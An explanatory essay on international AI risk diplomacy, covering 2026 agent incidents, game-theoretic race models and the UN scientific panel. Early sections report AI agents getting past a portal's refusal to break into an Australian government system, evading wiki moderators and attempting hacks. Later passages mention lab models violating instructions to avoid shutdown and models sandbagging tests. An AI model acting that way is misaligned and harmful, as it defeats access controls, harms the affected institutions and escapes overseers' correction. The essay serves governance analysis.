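# International dialogue on AI risk and shared principles for responding to AI threats

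## What the dialogue is about and the terms it uses

In the international dialogue on AI risk, allied and rival governments, and experts close to them, discuss what to do when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes serious harm across borders or is about to. They aim to agree on shared rules that settle in advance who does what, on what evidence and how fast. They are mostly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and with the agents that companies build on them. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act on its own towards goals, using the tools at its disposal.

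Suppose a company in one country builds such an agent, and the agent breaks into computer systems in several other countries. Whom must the company tell, who may order it to stop the agent, and under what rule?

### What happened in 2026

Many of the AI threats that the dialogue addresses have already occurred. An AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that the portal had refused the agent some information, and that the agent then found an unauthorised way in without being asked to. It did not reach any personal data. Australia's security agencies missed the intrusion. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September by emailing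 a department's generic address. Ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing twelve days later.

Press accounts differ on the date of the break-in. ABC News gives 18 July, while Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*, gives June. The June date fits better with the delay of nearly three months reported in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). On either date, Australia waited more than seven weeks.

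Other countries had their own cases. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents took over pages of a German wiki and that, when its moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site. Researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down, and the company apparently chose not to disclose the episode. In the United States, agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried a rudimentary hack on an Education Department website and failed, according to Huamani and Burke's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The research lab Transluce, which discovered the attempt, also found activity on other government sites that it could not clearly trace to OpenAI. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian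 government* (2026) reports that agents also targeted Canadian government sites, and that the evidence there and in the United States pointed to Google's agents as well as OpenAI's, though researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible.

So the company decided whom to tell and when, and it alone seems to have been able to stop the agents on the German wiki. In a statement that Satter reported for Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that AI companies still lacked an agreed way of reporting misalignment, the industry's word for unintended behaviour by AI. California and New York require developers to report certain safety incidents, in New York within about 72 hours, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website. But these state reporting duties do not require a company to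 warn the Australian government.

### Values, decision principles and treaties

A decision principle is a rule that governments agree on in advance and that specifies who must do what in a stated situation. For the Australian case, the rule might be that if a developer learns its agent has entered a foreign government's computer system without permission, the developer must suspend the agent at once, and the developer's home government must inform the affected government within 72 hours. An official on night duty could apply this rule, but a drafter would still have to settle ambiguities in the wording, such as what counts as learning of the intrusion.

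"AI must stay under human control" is a statement of values. Almost any government can sign it because it does not commit them to any particular act. If OpenAI, Washington and Canberra had all endorsed it in the spring of 2026, the email could still have gone to the same generic address on the same day. Such statements do help officials interpret a rule in unforeseen cases, because they record what the rule is for.

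Treaty obligations differ from other commitments in having legal force. States that join a treaty owe its performance to one another under international law, and a state that breaks it must answer for the breach. Legal force does not imply precision, since a treaty can contain vague aspirations as well as exact rules. Governments can therefore put the same decision principle into a treaty, a political declaration or an understanding between two agencies. Ignoring the principle has more serious consequences if it is in a treaty. But treaties usually take longer to conclude, often because parliaments have to approve them, which is a drawback when the technology changes within months.

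### The four threats

Government texts repeatedly name the same four dangers: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. GCSP's commentary finds them in material from the United States, China, the European Union, India, South Korea, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Some of this material is weaker evidence of governments' views than it appears. The Emirati framework comes from a company, G42, one of the Chinese frameworks comes from a laboratory in Shanghai, and the American bill was only a discussion draft. The texts also agree much more on the dangers than on how to respond to them.

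Cyberattacks cross borders because computers in every country run the same software, so a flaw found in one place exposes machines everywhere. Frontier models have become very good at finding such flaws. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. Defenders also benefit from this skill. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, with the help of advanced models, they fixed 423.

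Biological and chemical weapons are on the list because a capable model could supply expertise that a terrorist group lacks. The group can use a model hosted in another country, and people infected with a pathogen can carry it across borders.

Mass manipulation needs no physical presence, because an operator in one country can have AI agents talk to millions of people in another, in their own language. Developers can also train a model to be more persuasive. In research the Panel cites, additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Between 15% and 40% of the claims these models made were probably misinformation, but the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones.

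Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Such a system could act on computers in any country its network connection reaches. Loss of control is the most disputed of the four. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, a distinction that helps to explain the dispute. In a cyberattack or a weapons plot, the threat is a person who uses the model as a tool. In a loss of control, weak oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability that turns the system itself into the threat. People who regard AI as a normal technology, powerful but manageable, give this risk less weight than those who expect systems to become autonomous and stronger than their makers.

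The evidence so far suggests, but does not prove, that people could lose control of AI systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and the Panel concludes that developers lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. The Australian agent went beyond what its operators intended. On the German wiki, however, the agents' activity ended soon after OpenAI seems to have noticed it, so people could apparently still stop them in that case.

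### Talks, groups of states and promises

Official talks, which diplomats call track one, are meetings of government representatives who speak for their states. One example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states. It is also a forum, meaning a standing body or recurring meeting in which states can negotiate or consult. Unofficial talks bring together experts without government authority (track two), sometimes with officials who attend in a private capacity (track 1.5). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise an unofficial discussion held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Under such a rule an official can try out an idea without committing a government to it, but nobody can later hold the government to the idea.

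A binding commitment creates a legal duty. A non-binding commitment is a public promise that creates only political obligations, so a government that breaks it loses credibility and perhaps partners, but no court can enforce it. The declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, is non-binding and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal. Agreements that found an organisation generally bind their members once they enter into force, but that doesn't settle what this one would require members to do about a dangerous model.

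The same difference matters within a country. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. That order alone would not allow the US government to promise another country that it will check every American frontier model.

An alliance is a group of states bound by a treaty or a lasting political commitment. One example is NATO, whose members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. A bloc is a looser grouping, such as the signatories of Pax Silica. Members of an alliance often have secure communications and routinely share intelligence, which could help them carry out an AI agreement, whereas members of a bloc may share little beyond a text.

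### Thresholds, red lines, incidents and verification

A threshold is a measurable point at which an agreed action must be taken. It can be a capability, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack unaided, or an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. GCSP describes a rough international reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the lower figure, while 100,000 such chips at full efficiency would need less than twelve days. Compute is appealing as a measure partly because only an organisation with an enormous data centre can reach these amounts.

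Crossing a threshold triggers a step that the parties have planned, such as a test or a notification, and does not break a promise. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that the parties agree must never occur, such as an AI system launching a nuclear weapon on its own, so crossing one means that someone has already failed.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or escapes its intended limits, and a near miss is one that could have become an incident but did not. Small differences in wording change what governments would have to report. GCSP's list of possible critical incidents includes both autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and behaviour outside intended limits. The Australian break-in, which exposed data of little sensitivity, might not fit the first description but clearly fits the second. The failed attempt to hack the Education Department's website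 looks like a near miss if an incident requires harm. On a strict reading, though, an agent that tries to hack a website has already left its intended limits, so the attempt itself is an incident. An incident channel is a dedicated line through which governments warn each other of AI incidents. The news did not reach Australia through such a channel.

Verification means the ways one party checks that another is keeping its commitments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead uses the word for assessing whether an AI system functions as intended. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the first depends on the second. If a state promises to keep models that can design a pathogen off the market, for example, nobody can check the promise without a sound test for that ability. Some countries have an AI security institute (also called a safety institute), a government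 body that tests advanced models. But government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and some models may detect when they are being tested and deliberately perform worse.

### Who can act, and who has a stake

A government can order a company to stop an agent only if its laws cover the company or the machines that run the agent. For frontier models, mostly two governments have this power. The figures below are the Panel's for 2025. The computing shares refer to the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, so secret facilities could change them somewhat.

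| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

Private firms produced 91% of those notable models, so company managers make many of the decisions about safeguards and release unless a government steps in. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone can then download and run. The developer then cannot monitor how people use the model or recall it, so a government order to the developer achieves little.

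Other states have some leverage. One European company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia makes most leading-edge chips, so an agreement that relied on controlling the chip supply would need governments besides those of the United States and China. Most countries, however, have a stake mainly because they depend on AI systems they cannot build or inspect. 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

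In November 2026 the Panel was more hopeful. It concluded that countries can avoid many AI risks by adapting openly available models or building narrower systems for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). This is sound advice about the risks of depending on a foreign supplier, but it offers less protection against someone else's agent. OpenAI's agent reached Australia without Australia having to install anything. Alongside its advice, the Panel also called for effective guardrails on frontier models.

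Governments that want an agreed answer to the question about the agent have several tasks, roughly in this order. They have to judge whether rivals have enough reason to agree, and establish facts that all sides accept. Next they choose where to talk, whether in a worldwide forum, in an alliance or regional body, or directly between the United States and China. There they write the principles, set the thresholds for action, and decide who acts, on what evidence and with what measures. They also need a way to warn one another and handle an incident together. Finally, they have to check that everyone is complying and rehearse the response.

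## Why rival states might agree in advance, and what stops them

Two rival governments can both want to prevent an AI disaster but fail to agree on how, because each fears holding back while the other presses ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when that fear rules out agreement and when it only makes agreement difficult.

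### The game and its arithmetic

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to restrain their most dangerous AI development or to race. The table gives illustrative values for each outcome, first for State A and then for State B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 (or 3) |
| **A races** | 5 (or 3), 0 | 2, 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have had 4. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the familiar argument "if we don't build it, they will" assumes a game of this kind.

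If racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner would have to live with a dangerous system, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each state now does best by doing what the other does. Both restraining and both racing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

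In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. Let p be the probability that B restrains. Restraint gives A an average of 4p, while racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so restraint is better only if p is above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival equally likely to restrain or race will therefore race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Restraint would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability.

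An agreement can turn the first game into the second. Suppose B has a 50% chance of detecting that A is racing alone, and can then impose a penalty worth 4, for example by cutting off trade. The expected penalty is 2, so racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5. If the chance of detection is q, restraint is A's better choice when p is above 2/(1 + 4q). With a detection chance of 25% or less, restraint is never the better choice. Better verification reduces the trust that an agreement needs, but even with certain detection, A needs more than 40% confidence in B.

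The calculation assumes that the penalty is large enough to matter. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that no realistic commitment can change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. They are still hopeful, because they think a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, is so dangerous that it is already a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. So the disagreement is largely about how much a state would gain by racing alone.

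### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can trade safety for speed. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

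If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster among n teams with enmity e is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1 face a 50% chance of disaster, and five such teams face an 80% chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, their chance of disaster falls to zero.

Surprisingly, information raises the risk. If the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster. A team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners. This result does not mean that governments should withhold information from each other, because the teams in the model choose only once and cannot respond to what they learn afterwards. The model also assumes that the harm from a disaster never exceeds the value of winning, which makes racing look better than many governments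 would judge it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions that would lead companies to cooperate in such a race. These correspond closely to the numbers in the game: high trust, a large gain from joint restraint, a small loss from restraining alone, little to gain from racing alone, and a heavy loss if everyone races. They also considered why drug companies, which profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make those companies bear more of the cost of failures. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to create the equivalent by agreement.

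### When the danger outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when two states face one game or the other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, the state that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both move at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. A state that keeps to its normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both states' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

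Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the states can sustain joint restraint only if they estimate the harm from the danger, c, at more than 2. The model assumes that both governments make the same estimate, but in practice one may see a grave danger where the other sees an ordinary technology.

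*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a bleaker model, in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. Any state that slows down alone becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, and that omission largely determines the result. Even in this model, if ψ is 1 and the two states have equal capability, neither loses security when they slow down together, so this kind of rivalry only gives them a reason not to stop alone.

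If racing is dangerous enough, rivals do better when both choose safety. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn only 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players can each expect 59 points, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 × (1 − r), where r is the probability that accumulated risk leaves them with nothing. Racing together is therefore worse once r passes about 13%, even though the unsafe choice still earns more points in every round. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative shared risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

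*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause, which is safe, or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. The model allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas make a joint pause stable once that harm is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the first threshold falls to about 0.8. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it.

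These thresholds are only as reliable as the 15% figure, which comes from surveys about how AI will turn out overall, not how much danger racing adds. Two of the seven researchers also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Still, the paper refutes the claim that self-interest always favours racing.

### Trust and delay

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Their remarks describe a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from them in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such firms might still race. Each firm in their model can stop for good but cannot tell whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race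 to disaster. At high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can do harm at intermediate trust, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

Governments can usually resume development they have stopped, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can do the same. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured against a top development speed of 1, and danger arises when the leading system gets ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown if the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β). Constant racing is no longer an equilibrium if that rate is above (1 − g)α. Between these limits, either a joint slowdown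 or constant racing is possible. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

In an example at 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, which is enough to keep it racing. A slowdown can also fail in the middle range if firms can hide their progress for too long, because a firm that cheats keeps the lead it built in secret. Openness about capabilities helps here, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the other firm can respond. Both papers model firms, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only that the results might extend to the United States and China.

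### What agreeing before a crisis adds and costs

All these models concern the development of stronger systems, which is probably the hardest thing for rivals to limit. A government gives up much less by agreeing to warn another government when an agent has broken into the other's computers. A state that keeps this agreement while its rival breaks it may be embarrassed or give away some technical information, but it does not fall behind in AI development. Rivals could therefore agree on how to respond to incidents well before they agree to limit development.

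Agreeing beforehand saves time because states don't have to negotiate during an incident. After OpenAI reported the Medicare portal break-in, Australian ministers waited twelve days for a clear account of it. An existing rule that named the office to contact and the facts to report could have shortened the wait. States can also agree on a fair rule more easily before they know who will need it, though the United States and China can guess that their own companies will often be at fault.

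An agreed rule also makes states less likely to misread each other. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid may take it for an attack. If the agent's home state promptly sends the warning that both sides have rehearsed, an accident becomes a more believable explanation. States can also misread each other while developing AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that a state which races may convince its rival that racing is unavoidable, and so bring about the race it feared. They revise the usual payoffs so that racing alone and joint restraint are both worth 3 to a state, joint racing is worth 1, and restraining alone is worth 0. Even then, a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back does better to race.

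In a stag hunt, the states also have to settle on the same equilibrium. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot confer often coordinate on whatever option stands out to all of them, an option now called a focal point. A published rule can serve as a focal point because each government knows what the rule requires and knows that the other has read it too.

Committing in advance also reduces officials' flexibility, and the next incident may not resemble the one they planned for. A duty to shut down an agent at once, for example, could stop investigators from watching what it does. Rules also go out of date. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but they expect better algorithms to let developers build much more capable models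 below that limit, so they allow the parties to change it. Even so, they want a draft ready before leaders are willing to act, so that governments can adopt it quickly.

A rival could also sign a promise and then race in secret. Governments can limit the damage by making promises conditional, so that each may withdraw as soon as the other cheats. Suppose that in the stag hunt, a right to withdraw quickly raises the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1. Restraint is then the better choice when p is above 1/2 instead of 2/3. But this right also makes it easier to leave on a pretext, so the parties would need to agree on what counts as evidence of cheating.

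### Sovereignty, distrust and commercial advantage

In September 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why. The Trump administration believed that international bodies would burden innovation, promote cultural agendas at odds with American values and give China more influence. It preferred to set standards by spreading American technology. Many developing countries also invoke sovereignty, but they do so because they want a say in rules that richer states might otherwise write for them.

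Decision principles can meet much of this objection because they need no central authority. Each government can promise the others only that, in stated situations, it will give orders to its own companies under its own laws. The US government has accepted non-binding international texts before, including the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term. But CSIS took the 2025 speech as a sign of scepticism towards voluntary compacts too. The speaker, White House technology official Michael Kratsios, also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". A government that holds this view will put c close to zero in RAND's model, which leaves it in a prisoner's dilemma. Agreement on cyberattacks looks more promising, since officials can take them seriously without believing that AI threatens human survival.

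Each side also has grounds to distrust the other's diplomacy. China supports governance through the UN, but CSIS considers this partly a way to weaken American leadership. Chinese officials see American export controls as an attempt to hold their country back. An agreement can still work without good intentions if each side can detect cheating and respond to it. Governments can begin with promises that are easy to keep and check, such as answering a warning within a fixed time, and then extend them. The case for such agreements is weaker for hidden research, which may be detected too late. Inspections strict enough to find it could also expose secrets, a risk that Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

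Commercial advantage gives a state a strong reason not to pause AI development alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint rule avoids most of this loss because it binds both sides' companies, although a leader still gives up part of its lead if the rule lets others catch up. Some companies say they want such a rule. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics say government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models would spare smaller firms much of the burden but could still make it harder for a new company to reach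 the frontier.

### What states without frontier developers can offer or withhold

Most states have no frontier developer to restrain, but an agreement between the United States and China would not last long without them. Scher and colleagues expect that if only those two countries stopped, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, though this is a rough estimate. Other states' participation therefore becomes more valuable the longer the two countries want restraint to last. In return for joining, the proposed agreement would offer these states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused could face sanctions. Only the United States and China would sit on its executive council at first, but states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development could join the council later.

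Some middle powers have that leverage. The governments that host ASML and TSMC could withhold chipmaking machines or chips from a state that broke an agreement, which would help impose the penalty assumed in the earlier calculation. The European Union could deny a company access to its market. If these threats were carried out, the home companies would lose sales and the target might retaliate. Several of these governments also rely on the United States for defence, so they are unlikely to use this leverage against Washington.

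They can also offer help that the leaders cannot easily provide themselves. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, suggests that Britain could act as a link between governments because it has strong safety research, belongs to Pax Silica and talks to both Washington and Beijing. Smaller coalitions could agree on common terms, test methods and formats for incident reports. Costa Rica has proposed reaching a minimum version of this by 2027. Chatham House concedes that such work cannot bind the United States or China, but it could give them a ready-made system to join.

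Chatham House also recommends that countries pool computing power to depend less on the two leaders. This adds little to the race if they use it to run existing models or build specialised ones. Training a frontier model would make them another competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors usually mean more danger. Middle powers could offer not to train one in exchange for guaranteed access to the leaders' models and a say in the rules.

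## Preparing the ground: scientific assessments and unofficial expert talks

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will usually disagree about what to do. In RAND's example, two states could sustain joint restraint only if both estimated the harm from racing at more than 2. If Beijing estimates it at 3 and Washington at 1, Washington will race regardless of what Beijing does, and Beijing will do better to race too, although it would have preferred mutual restraint. Negotiators can't easily resolve this by bargaining, because the two governments disagree about the facts.

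Narrower rules also require shared facts. If governments promise to warn each other when a model can help a novice make a pathogen, they need a test for that ability whose results they all trust.

Governments can narrow their differences through a joint scientific assessment, in which experts from many countries review the published evidence and write down what it supports. They can also use private talks, in which a smaller group of experts discusses what each side fears and might accept. An assessment gives every government the same text to cite, but it leaves out secret information and most political questions. Private talks can address the political questions, but outsiders cannot verify much of what happens in them.

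### The two scientific assessments

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February.

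Governments advise on this report but do not control it. According to the notice of the report by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The 29 include China but not the United States, although many American researchers took part. A team of more than 30 writers sends early drafts to outside specialists, then a combined draft to the advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but no Chinese developer. The writers decide which comments to accept. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the chair had the final say.

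The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more political origin. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and an open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members, with no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them for three years in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records a vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", though its members include two Americans and two Chinese researchers.

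| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Role of governments | 29 nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| American position | Nominated no adviser | Voted against appointing the members |
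| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such measures remain voluntary. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk entrenching a bad rule if they act early and acting too late if they wait for proof.

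The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly found that developers set their own danger thresholds, with no standard test or outside check. Governments and companies use more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, but rarely measure whether they work. The panel also acknowledged gaps in the evidence. For example, studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the panel considers the extent of that risk poorly understood.

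The panel's members first met in March. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, told a United Nations briefing on 1 July that they drafted the report in about a month and a half. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it. Speed matters because measurements of AI soon become outdated. One study the panel cites found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, so a year-old measurement is too low by a factor of three to eight. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

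The Safety Report and the UN panel's report overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma. In a July 2026 discussion recorded by Tanner and colleagues, officials and experts attributed converging views across forums partly to the two reports. Some of that convergence therefore reflects the same people and evidence appearing in both. The UN panel does add a wider range of nationalities, including Russian and Iranian members who accepted the text in broad terms, though not necessarily every point.

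The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI. Rival governments may most want to know about each other's military systems, but they will learn little about those from either assessment.

### Why the panel declined to recommend policy

At the July briefing, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. He distinguished questions of fact, such as how often an AI agent disobeys its instructions, from questions of preference, such as how much disobedience a society should tolerate. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions can be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

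A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing their findings without getting governments to act. Bengio answered that the UN had given the political task to a separate body, the Global Dialogue, and that scientists could still campaign in their own names, as both co-chairs do.

The division of labour is sensible, particularly when the United States, the most powerful member state, already suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI. But the panel has not fully kept to it. Its report calls platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option". An American official who opposes a UN role will probably read that as a recommendation.

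The panel could also help governments more without choosing for them. For example, it could estimate how many models a given compute threshold would cover and how many dangerous ones it would miss. Its planned brief on how well governance instruments work could supply such evidence.

### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel asks the public for trust it has not yet earned. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and its report includes no declarations of members' interests. Its mandate is to document disagreement, but readers cannot see who disagreed about what. The panel warns that developers test their own systems, yet it relies heavily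 on evidence from developers and groups close to them. It also gives catastrophic risk more prominence than everyday harms without explaining how it ranked its topics.

Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this proves anyone has captured the panel. They ask it to publish its methods, minority views and members' interests, and to set up a committee on conflicts of interest. They also want pooled funding and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate. Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so not all the critics oppose the idea.

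The United Nations' published answers about the panel predate the article but address part of the criticism. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. According to the panel's report, its drafting staff answer to the panel on content. These rules offer some protection against political editing, but they do not let outsiders check members' interests or see how the panel settled disagreements. Britain had asked the panel in February to agree on such procedures and make them public.

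Readers most need to know who decided on a finding, and how, when the finding is hard to check. Anyone can compare the panel's figures on computing power with their source, but its choice of which dangers to put first is harder to check.

Governments also disagree about whether to stay out of the panel's work. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, and richer countries fiercely opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This invites political haggling over the science, but it also makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later. The AI panel avoids the haggling but doesn't commit governments to its findings in this way. It is also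 much faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years and go through far more review.

### "Essential Convergence" and the meaning of similar words

Governments that accept the same science may still want different rules. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, therefore compares what governments already do. It separates supply-side measures, which bind developers, from demand-side measures, which importing countries impose on any AI system used in their markets. Supply-side measures include safety tests before release and duties to report incidents, and China, the EU, Brazil, South Korea and the United States use or are developing different mixes of such rules. On the demand side, a country can require certification or insurance, or refuse to buy unsafe systems for its public services.

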